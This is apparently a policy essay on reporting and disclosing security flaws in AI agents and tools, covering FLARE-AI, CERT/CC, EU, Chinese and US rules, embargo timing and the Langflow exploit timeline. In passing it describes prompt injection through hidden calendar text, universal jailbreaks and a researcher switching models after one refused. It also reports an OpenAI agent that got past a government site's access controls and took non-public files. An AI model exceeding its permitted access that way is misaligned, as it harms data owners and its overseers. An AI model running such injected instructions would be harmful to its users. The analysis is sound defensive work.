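For GitSpawn, this would have saved Rosales from filling in several forms. It would not have told him which other agents had the flaw, because the suggestions depend on the systems the finder names. The same limit applies to a weakness inherited from an undisclosed base model, such as Kimi K2.5 when Composer 2 came out. Longpre and colleagues leave for future development the handling of flaws that spread through fine-tuning, shared training data or another company's model.

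There is still little evidence that FLARE-AI works in practice. In July 2026 its website was running as a demo, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. The paper's evidence comes from sessions in which security researchers used prototypes to report flaws they had already found. The researchers pointed out confusing terms and missing options, which the developers corrected. Longpre and colleagues leave to later research how FLARE-AI affects the number of reports, the work of sorting them and the coordination between companies.

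### More reports, or better ones

Before the form existed, Longpre and another group of researchers argued for a common system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which two of them summarise in Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025). They ask for a standard flaw report, legal protection for people who report flaws, and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass reports to everyone affected. If the flaw is in a model's output, the report should state how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. A company could then compare an attack that works on one email in five with one that works almost every time, and other developers could check whether the same prompts affect their own models.

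They reason that developers can't foresee every use of a general-purpose system, and that flaws often affect several companies' products. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* makes a similar case for jailbreaks. One of its writers found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. People who find such combinations need somewhere to report them, because attackers can find them too.

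Companies reply that they already get more reports than they can check. In GitLab's *Securing the software factory at machine speed* (2026), the company's head of security says its bug bounty received just over 3,600 reports in 90 days, compared with 1,440 in all of 2024. Intake was about six times the 2025 rate. GitLab's published CVE records rose more slowly, to about two and a half times the 2025 rate, with 317 by mid-September 2026 compared with 181 in all of 2025. The difference may include wrong or duplicate reports as well as real flaws that GitLab has not yet dealt with.

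Apple received many poor AI-written reports and responded by limiting how many each researcher could submit. As a result, the Italian start-up Bynario couldn't report a serious macOS flaw that could give an attacker full control of a computer. The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*, which draws on the *Financial Times*, adds that researchers can ask for a higher limit and that Apple has since contacted Bynario. A limit that doesn't depend on quality will sometimes block reports of serious flaws.

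A common form could ease the overload or worsen it. It collects the model, version and means of access, which companies otherwise have to request by email. But it also lets senders submit the same report to more recipients with almost no extra effort, and each recipient still has to check it. El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas* reports specialists' concern that FLARE-AI will have to filter out irrelevant reports and win the support of bodies with enough authority to validate the rest.

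Security researchers suggested that FLARE-AI detect reports that differ only in wording. That would help with repeated prompts, but similar reports can also describe separate flaws. For example, the agent makers had to write different fixes for GitSpawn, even though the reports would look nearly identical.

### What CERT/CC can add

CERT/CC could do the checking once and then contact everyone affected. Its staff published *Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems* in 2024. Longpre and colleagues cite it as evidence that coordinators have begun to handle AI vulnerabilities, but found that few AI researchers knew about CERT/CC, CISA or MITRE. Carnegie Mellon University traces FLARE-AI to a 2024 workshop whose participants wanted standard reports and more disclosure programmes.

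Coordination bodies advised FLARE-AI's developers that reports should use the existing catalogues of software weaknesses and state who else had been told, and how, so that two coordinators wouldn't do the same work. They also objected to labelling incidents "real-world", since a flaw in a released product is real before it hurts anyone. The form should ask whether harm has already occurred.

CERT/CC can recommend precautions without a vendor's help, as it did in its MS-Agent and SGLang notices, but the repair still depends on the vendor. Hosted services are harder for a coordinator to handle because customers often can't see which version they are using, and nobody outside the company can reproduce the flaw once the company has changed the service.

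### Reports of weaknesses and reports of harm

Lists of AI incidents often include vulnerabilities too. OECD's *GhostApproval Symlink Flaw Enables Remote Code Execution via AI Coding Assistants* (2026) is an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, although Wiz, which demonstrated the flaw, named no victims. PointGuard AI's list of "incidents" likewise includes both laboratory demonstrations and actual thefts.

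Vulnerability reports and incident notices should go to different people. A vulnerability report should go to whoever can fix the product, with the affected versions and the steps to reproduce the flaw, and often has to stay private for a while. After an incident, the victims need to know quickly, even if no product needs fixing. PointGuard AI records a case in which an OpenAI agent got past the access controls of an Australian government website for health statistics and retrieved files that weren't public. Notifying the government took 84 days. A system for reporting vulnerabilities to AI companies would not have helped, because in this case the AI company had to notify the government.

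Most legal duties cover only part of this ground, and lawmakers have drawn the boundaries in different places.

### The European duty since September 2026

Since 11 September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report two kinds of event to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They send a single report through a shared platform. The time limits run from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the event, except for the final report:

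| | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting | A severe incident affecting the product's security |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Fuller notice | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | One month after the fuller notice |

The manufacturer must also inform the affected users. This would address much of Aonan Guan's complaint about silent vendors, but only after an attack. For a vulnerability, the duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it maliciously. Researchers found GitSpawn and GhostApproval, and those findings alone would not have triggered the duty. The theft of credentials through LiteLLM in March 2026 is closer to what the Act means by a severe incident, but it happened before the duty began.

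The Act covers hardware and software that a company supplies commercially in the EU and that can connect to a device or network. This clearly includes a coding agent that runs on the customer's computer. The Act also covers online processing that a product needs to perform one of its functions, if the manufacturer designed that processing or had it designed. A chatbot that people use only through a website is generally a service rather than a product, and falls under other rules. The status of a rented model that an agent calls over the internet is less clear. A file of model parameters is also hard to classify, because the Act defines software as computer code. The Act excludes medical devices, which have their own rules.

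The Act doesn't cover open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, which probably excludes many volunteer projects. An organisation, such as a foundation, that gives lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use counts as a "steward". Stewards have a lighter reporting duty, and authorities can't fine them. A company that builds an open-source inference server into a product it sells has the full reporting duty for that product.

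From December 2027, when most of the Act takes effect, manufacturers that find a vulnerability in a component must also report it to whoever maintains the component. A company that discovered a flaw in its copy of SGLang would have to tell SGLang's maintainers. This requirement does not cover telling other companies that use SGLang, which would depend on the maintainers to warn them.

The reporting duty already applies to older products still on the market. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports that companies must file under several other EU laws. That could reduce paperwork, but it wouldn't extend the Act's reporting duty to unexploited vulnerabilities.

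### China's two-day rule and the pact of 2026

China's 2021 rules require a company to report a vulnerability in its network products, including software, within two days of learning of it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The reports go to the industry ministry's platform, which passes them on to the national cybersecurity notification centre and the national emergency response team.

Rosales sent the GitSpawn report about Qwen Code on 7 July, and Alibaba's response centre accepted it. If the rule covers Qwen Code, the ministry should have received the details within days, but the product still had no fix on 1 September. For most of those eight weeks, the government could therefore have had details of the attack that users lacked.

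The rules also cover the supply chain more fully than the European reporting duty does. A company must immediately notify the maker of a faulty component, and must tell affected users, including companies further down the chain, if they need to install an update. This would work better for a fault in an inference server whose customers are known than for one in a base model that anyone can download, since the model's developer may have no list of the companies that built on it.

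Individual researchers are encouraged, but not required, to report to the ministry. If they want to publish before a fix is ready, they must first consult the maker and report to the authorities. They may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. A Chinese researcher could therefore report a flaw in Claude Code to Anthropic, but sending it to CERT/CC or a foreign database before publication could break the rules. It would also be risky for that researcher to use an international form that copies each report to several recipients.

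In December 2021 the ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told it about Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a popular logging library. The company's staff had reported the flaw to the library's maintainers.

On 10 November 2026 the ministry's platform and 17 others that collect vulnerability reports signed a voluntary pact. The signatories include platforms run by security companies, two run by Alibaba Cloud, and one for open-source software (IT之家, 2026). The pact applies to software in general, and its 18 articles cover how platforms register with the government, manage their users, run testing events, and collect, assess, handle and publish vulnerabilities. The announcement promises closer cooperation but doesn't explain whether a report to one platform will reach the others, which a researcher who finds a flaw in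 several agents would want to know.

### Narrower duties in the United States

No general US law requires a software company to tell the government about an unfixed vulnerability. Medical-device makers must have a disclosure procedure, and federal civilian agencies and their technology contractors must have policies for receiving vulnerability reports. These rules don't require a company that receives a report to warn other companies whose products have the same flaw.

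More US duties concern incidents. Companies listed on the stock market must publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law mainly covers catastrophic dangers, such as a loss of control that injures someone, so a flaw that lets an attacker run a program through a coding agent would not normally have to be reported.

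A bill in Congress would go further towards a common system. El Destape reports that it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop rules for reporting AI flaws and maintain a central database. The database would help researchers see whether someone had already found the same flaw in another product, but it could speed up repairs only if someone also contacted the companies concerned.

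### Where the delay occurs

Wiz took three weeks to notify all six companies, which probably included time to test their products. The three companies that fixed the flaw then took about 12 to 14 weeks to do so. A form that reached everyone on the first day would have saved at most three weeks, so a common channel would make a large difference only if it also helped companies assess and repair flaws.

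Researchers could test this with new flaws that affect several companies and that nobody is known to have exploited. For each flaw, they would choose at random whether the finder contacts the companies separately, sends one FLARE-AI report to all of them, or asks CERT/CC to coordinate. For each product, they would measure the time from when the finder confirms the flaw until the right team has the report, until that team has reproduced the flaw, and until customers can get a fix.

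A second team would test similar products that the finder hadn't named, since a channel that quickly reaches five companies may still miss five others. Companies would record the hours they spent on every report, including useless ones. The comparison should treat each flaw as one case, because companies that receive the same report face similar repairs. Detecting a difference of a few weeks would therefore require dozens of such flaws and the cooperation of companies that now handle them separately.

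## How long a flaw should stay secret

Amazon, Google and Cursor each took about three months to fix the symbolic-link flaw that Wiz reported to them, and their customers knew nothing about it in the meantime. An embargo like this protects users if attackers don't find the flaw themselves, nobody leaks it, and the vendor spends the time on a fix. After publication, users have to install the fix before attackers can exploit the flaw.

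The risk of a long embargo depends mostly on how likely attackers are to find the flaw. If there is a 1% chance each day that an attacker finds it, the chance that at least one has found it is 13% after 14 days, 36% after 45 days and 60% after 90 days. If the daily chance is 0.1%, the total is still under 9% after 90 days. AI tools probably raise the daily chance, because attackers can run much the same models as researchers. But publishing without a fix reveals the flaw to every attacker at once, so a high chance of rediscovery is mainly a reason to fix the flaw sooner.

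### Langflow in March 2026

Langflow, the visual agent builder, lets users share an agent as a public chatbot that anyone with the link can use without logging in. The server was supposed to run the steps the chatbot's owner had saved, but it also accepted replacement steps from visitors and ran any Python code in them. OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026) gives this flaw, CVE-2026-33017, a CVSS score of 9.3.

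Aviral Srivastava reported the flaw privately on 25 February, according to his account on HackerNoon. The maintainers answered about two weeks later, after a couple of reminders, and added a fix to the public source code on 10 March. They then closed the advisory without publishing it, but published it after Srivastava explained that customers' tools wouldn't warn customers about the flaw without an identifier. He dates the advisory to 16 March, while OSV dates it to 20:05 UTC on 17 March.

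The security company Sysdig set up decoy Langflow servers within hours. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) puts the first attack at 16:04 UTC on 18 March, 20 hours after the time in OSV's record. An automatic scanner sent the first requests, and within a few more hours an attacker was copying access keys from a decoy. The decoys would have missed any attacks made before they were running.

The advisory contained a complete working demonstration, although Sysdig said that no exploit code was public at the time and that the attackers must therefore have built their own from the advisory's description. OSV's copy of the advisory, last changed 11 minutes after publication, includes the demonstration. Levin (2026), in *depthfirst Finds Unauthenticated RCE in Langflow*, had also described the flaw and outlined the attack in a post dated 10 February, before Srivastava's report. Levin wrote that Langflow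 had contained the flaw "until recently", so he may have thought it was already fixed. The 20 hours therefore show how quickly attackers use a published exploit, but are poor evidence of how quickly they can write one, with or without AI.

CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue on 25 March, according to its own entry in the CVE record (MITRE's *Langflow has Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Public Flow Build Endpoint*, 2026) and SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list*. Federal agencies had until 8 April to deal with it, according to the copy of the listing in GCVE's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026).

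On 26 March, Langflow still had no official release with a working fix. In *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, Engelberg and Ouzan (2026) tested version 1.8.2, which Langflow's release notes and public databases described as fixed, and the attack still worked. The working fix was in version 1.9.0, which the maintainers had not yet released. CISA's listing allowed agencies to stop using Langflow if they had no other remedy, and Engelberg and Ouzan advised users to switch to a development build.

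A different publication date would have changed what users could do:

| If the advisory had come out | What users could have done | What was already public |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February, with no embargo | Close the server to strangers | Levin's post |
| 10 March, with the fix in the source code | Close the server, or run unreleased code | Levin's post and the fix |
| 17 March, as happened | The same, though some trusted 1.8.2 | Levin's post and the fix |
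| On the day 1.9.0 came out | Install a working fix | Levin's post and the fix, for longer |

A shorter embargo would have warned users sooner, but also given attackers the demonstration sooner. CERT/CC's usual 45 days would have run until 11 April. The extra time would have helped only if the maintainers had used it to release 1.9.0 and no attacker had noticed Levin's post or the public fix. The order of events seems to have mattered more than the length of the embargo. The maintainers could have released the fix as soon as it became visible and left the demonstration out of the advisory. MONAI Label's maintainers also had a fix visible in public code long before they released it.

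Attackers took much longer to exploit another Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-5027, which let them write files outside the intended folder. Tenable tried three times to contact the maintainers, according to The Hacker News (2026), and published the flaw on 27 March. The Stack quotes the security company VulnCheck reporting attacks on 9 June, 74 days later. Both flaws were serious, and VulnCheck counted about 7,000 Langflow servers reachable from the internet, according to SecurityWeek. The ready-made demonstration may explain some of the difference, but the 20-hour case alone shouldn't set the rule for all such software.

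### When a fix gives the flaw away

Open-source developers often write and review fixes in public, so an attacker may learn of a flaw before there is an advisory. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, the Cambridge computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy (2026) describes proposing a fix for a path traversal flaw in cohttp, a web library for the programming language OCaml, and seeing matching requests arrive at his own website within minutes. He then gave his AI agents a rough idea of the problem, and they found the flaw. Willison (2026) reports that Madhavapeddy switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro when Claude Fable refused the task, so one developer's safeguards didn't prevent this use of AI.

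Madhavapeddy (2026) thinks embargoes no longer give projects extra time, because "the fix is less important than the knowledge of its existence". According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), he wants projects to patch and release faster.

The requests to his website are suggestive, but scanners try path traversal on websites all the time, so some might have arrived anyway. His experiment is better evidence that a hint can be enough, but he knew the hint was true. An attacker who follows up every rumour will waste effort on false ones, and one successful search doesn't show how much effort that would be.

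Embargoes in open-source projects were leaking before AI agents could do this. Jericho (2026), in *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead*, gives the example of Dirty Frag, a Linux kernel flaw. Another researcher noticed the public fix, worked out what it was for, and published an exploit on 7 May 2026, five days before the embargo was due to end. Jericho also recalls a Windows flaw that at least six people had found independently by 2009.

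AI makes such coincidences more likely. In Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026), Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, complains that different people keep reporting the same flaws because they use the same tools. Attackers with those tools would presumably find many of them too. Jericho cites an experiment in which AISLE gave eight small, cheap models the code containing a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic's Mythos had found, and all eight detected it. Finding a flaw in a selected piece of code is much easier than finding it in a whole project, but an attacker who has seen the fix knows which piece to look at.

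Some maintainers have considered giving up embargoes for flaws found with AI. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, raised the idea on a security mailing list in April. Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that the decision should depend on how hard the flaw was to find. If it was cheap to find, someone running a small model on a home computer can find it again, but few people can repeat a discovery that cost Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars. Dahlman also argued that dropping the embargo doesn't produce a fix any sooner and forces maintainers to interrupt other work, which they should do only in a real emergency.

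Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, accepts that secrecy is worth less now that attackers can use their own models to find flaws. But he adds in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that attackers probably have the same trouble as maintainers in telling real flaws from false ones. A published advisory shows them which flaw is real. This is a good reason to keep a confirmed flaw quiet for a few days while a fix is nearly ready, even if somebody else could have found it, but a much weaker reason to wait three months.

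### More reports than maintainers can fix

A deadline puts pressure on a vendor that could fix a flaw quickly but has other priorities. It does less to speed up volunteers who already have more reports than they can handle. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which used Mythos Preview to search open-source software, shows how far patches can lag behind findings. By June 2026 the model had produced 23,019 findings, according to Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. Anthropic's public count showed 1,596 vulnerabilities reported to 281 projects, and 97 of those vulnerabilities had a patch.

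About 6% of the reported flaws had been visibly fixed. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) calls this a lower bound because some maintainers ship fixes without announcing them. Many reports were also only weeks old. But the programme was verifying about 25 flaws a day while maintainers visibly fixed one or two, and about 95% of the reported flaws had no public advisory.

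Anthropic has attached disclosure deadlines to these reports and expects details to come out as the deadlines expire, according to Risky Bulletin. At 1.5 fixes a day, maintainers would fix 135 more flaws in 90 days. Under a strict 90-day deadline, over 1,300 flaws would then be published without a visible fix, compared with Google Project Zero's 95. Maintainers have probably sped up since June, but a company that finds flaws this fast has to consider how many it reports to a project at once, as well as how long it waits before publishing them. Including a tested patch with each report would also help.

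The 72-hour rule in the CVE Program's pilot lets OpenAI and Anthropic publish some catalogue entries much sooner. If a flaw has no fix yet, even a short description might be the kind of hint Madhavapeddy worries about.

The queue also delays warnings about flaws that maintainers have already fixed. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, received about 20 security reports in ten years and then over 40 in a month. Willison quotes him saying that GitHub now takes three to four weeks to assign a CVE identifier, up from two or three days. He has to release fixes without an identifier, so attackers can study the fix before customers' scanners can flag the old version.

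Other organizations besides Apple are also limiting the reports they accept. Google stopped taking submissions to its bounty for open-source software on 1 October 2026 and will reconsider in early 2027, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*. The curl project stopped paying for reports in January but still accepts them. GitHub's bounty now requires a working demonstration with every report, according to Help Net Security.

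These limits save time, but they also affect what becomes public. A researcher whose report nobody will read has little reason to keep it secret, and some people Pwn2Own turned away released their findings. Requiring a demonstration filters out imaginary flaws, but it also means more reports contain a working exploit. Maintainers should remove the exploit before they turn the report into an advisory, but Langflow's maintainers did not.

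### Techniques with no complete fix

A prompt injection technique that works on many companies' agents may never have a complete fix, so somebody has to decide when to make it public without waiting for one.

The case for publishing a flaw is that customers can protect themselves without a patch. If a company learns that a hidden line in a calendar invitation can control its agent, it can disconnect the calendar or remove the agent's access to passwords. It can't decide to do either while the vendor and the finder keep the technique secret, though attackers may already know it. A long embargo also lets the vendor keep selling the agent for uses the vendor knows are unsafe.

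The case against publishing is that the technique may keep working. After an ordinary flaw becomes public, it becomes less useful to attackers as customers update. A good injection stays useful until the models change, and it can work against products the finder never tested. For instance, the attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's second contest often also worked on other models. Publishing their exact text would have let people with no skill copy them, and many customers can't easily remove the permissions that make their agents useful.

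Partial publication, which Dziemian and colleagues chose for that contest, avoids some of this. A finder could publish the kind of attack, the products tested, how often it worked and which permissions to remove, and send the attack's exact wording privately to vendors. An attacker's AI might reconstruct the wording from that description, as Madhavapeddy's AI did with a software flaw. But that takes some effort, and most customers don't need the wording to act on the warning.

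Companies that build their own agents do need details of the technique, because they can't test their defences without them. A coordinator such as CERT/CC could share the details with these companies, but the more companies receive them, the sooner they will leak. Once attackers are using the technique openly, there is little reason to keep it secret. Sunkavally (2025), in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, justified publishing full details of an earlier Langflow flaw on the grounds that somebody else had already released an exploit.

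This seems a better default than full publication or silence. It would suit hidden text that misleads a model better than a fault like GitSpawn, where naming the Git setting reveals most of the attack. For faults like GitSpawn, the finder should set a disclosure date, because each agent's maker can fix its own harness.

### Timing attacks and updates

Sysdig cites a median of about 20 days for organisations to install a patch. It also cites figures from a project called Zero Day Clock, which put the median time to exploit a vulnerability at 771 days in 2018 and only hours in 2024. The Zero Day Clock medians can only include vulnerabilities that somebody exploited, so they don't show how many were never attacked. None of these figures is specific to agents or model development platforms.

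A better study would follow every serious flaw in a fixed list of such products for a year, including those that attract no attention. For each, researchers would record the first public trace, the advisory, the first release that really fixes the flaw, and the day by which half of the exposed installations are running it. Decoy servers would have to run all year and store their traffic so that, when a flaw became public, researchers could search the earlier records for attacks nobody had recognised at the time. Flaws with no attack by the end of the year should stay in the calculation, since leaving them out would make attackers look faster than they are.

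To measure rediscovery, maintainers could publish how often a second person reports an embargoed flaw, and how many days after the first report. Long embargoes would look fairly safe if this happened to 1% of flaws within 90 days, but each extra week of secrecy would be hard to justify if it happened to half of them within two weeks. Reports from honest researchers are an imperfect guide to how often attackers find the same flaws, but attackers' discoveries are much harder to count.

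Madhavapeddy's argument needs a different test. Projects could randomly choose which fixes to develop in public and which to keep private until release, then compare how soon attacks exploiting each flaw reach their decoy systems. Researchers could also give agents a mixture of true and false rumours about old versions of software, and record how often the agents find a real flaw and what it costs. If agents can turn most true rumours into exploits for a few dollars, maintainers should keep fixes private until users can install them. If agents mostly chase false leads, a short public review would do little harm.
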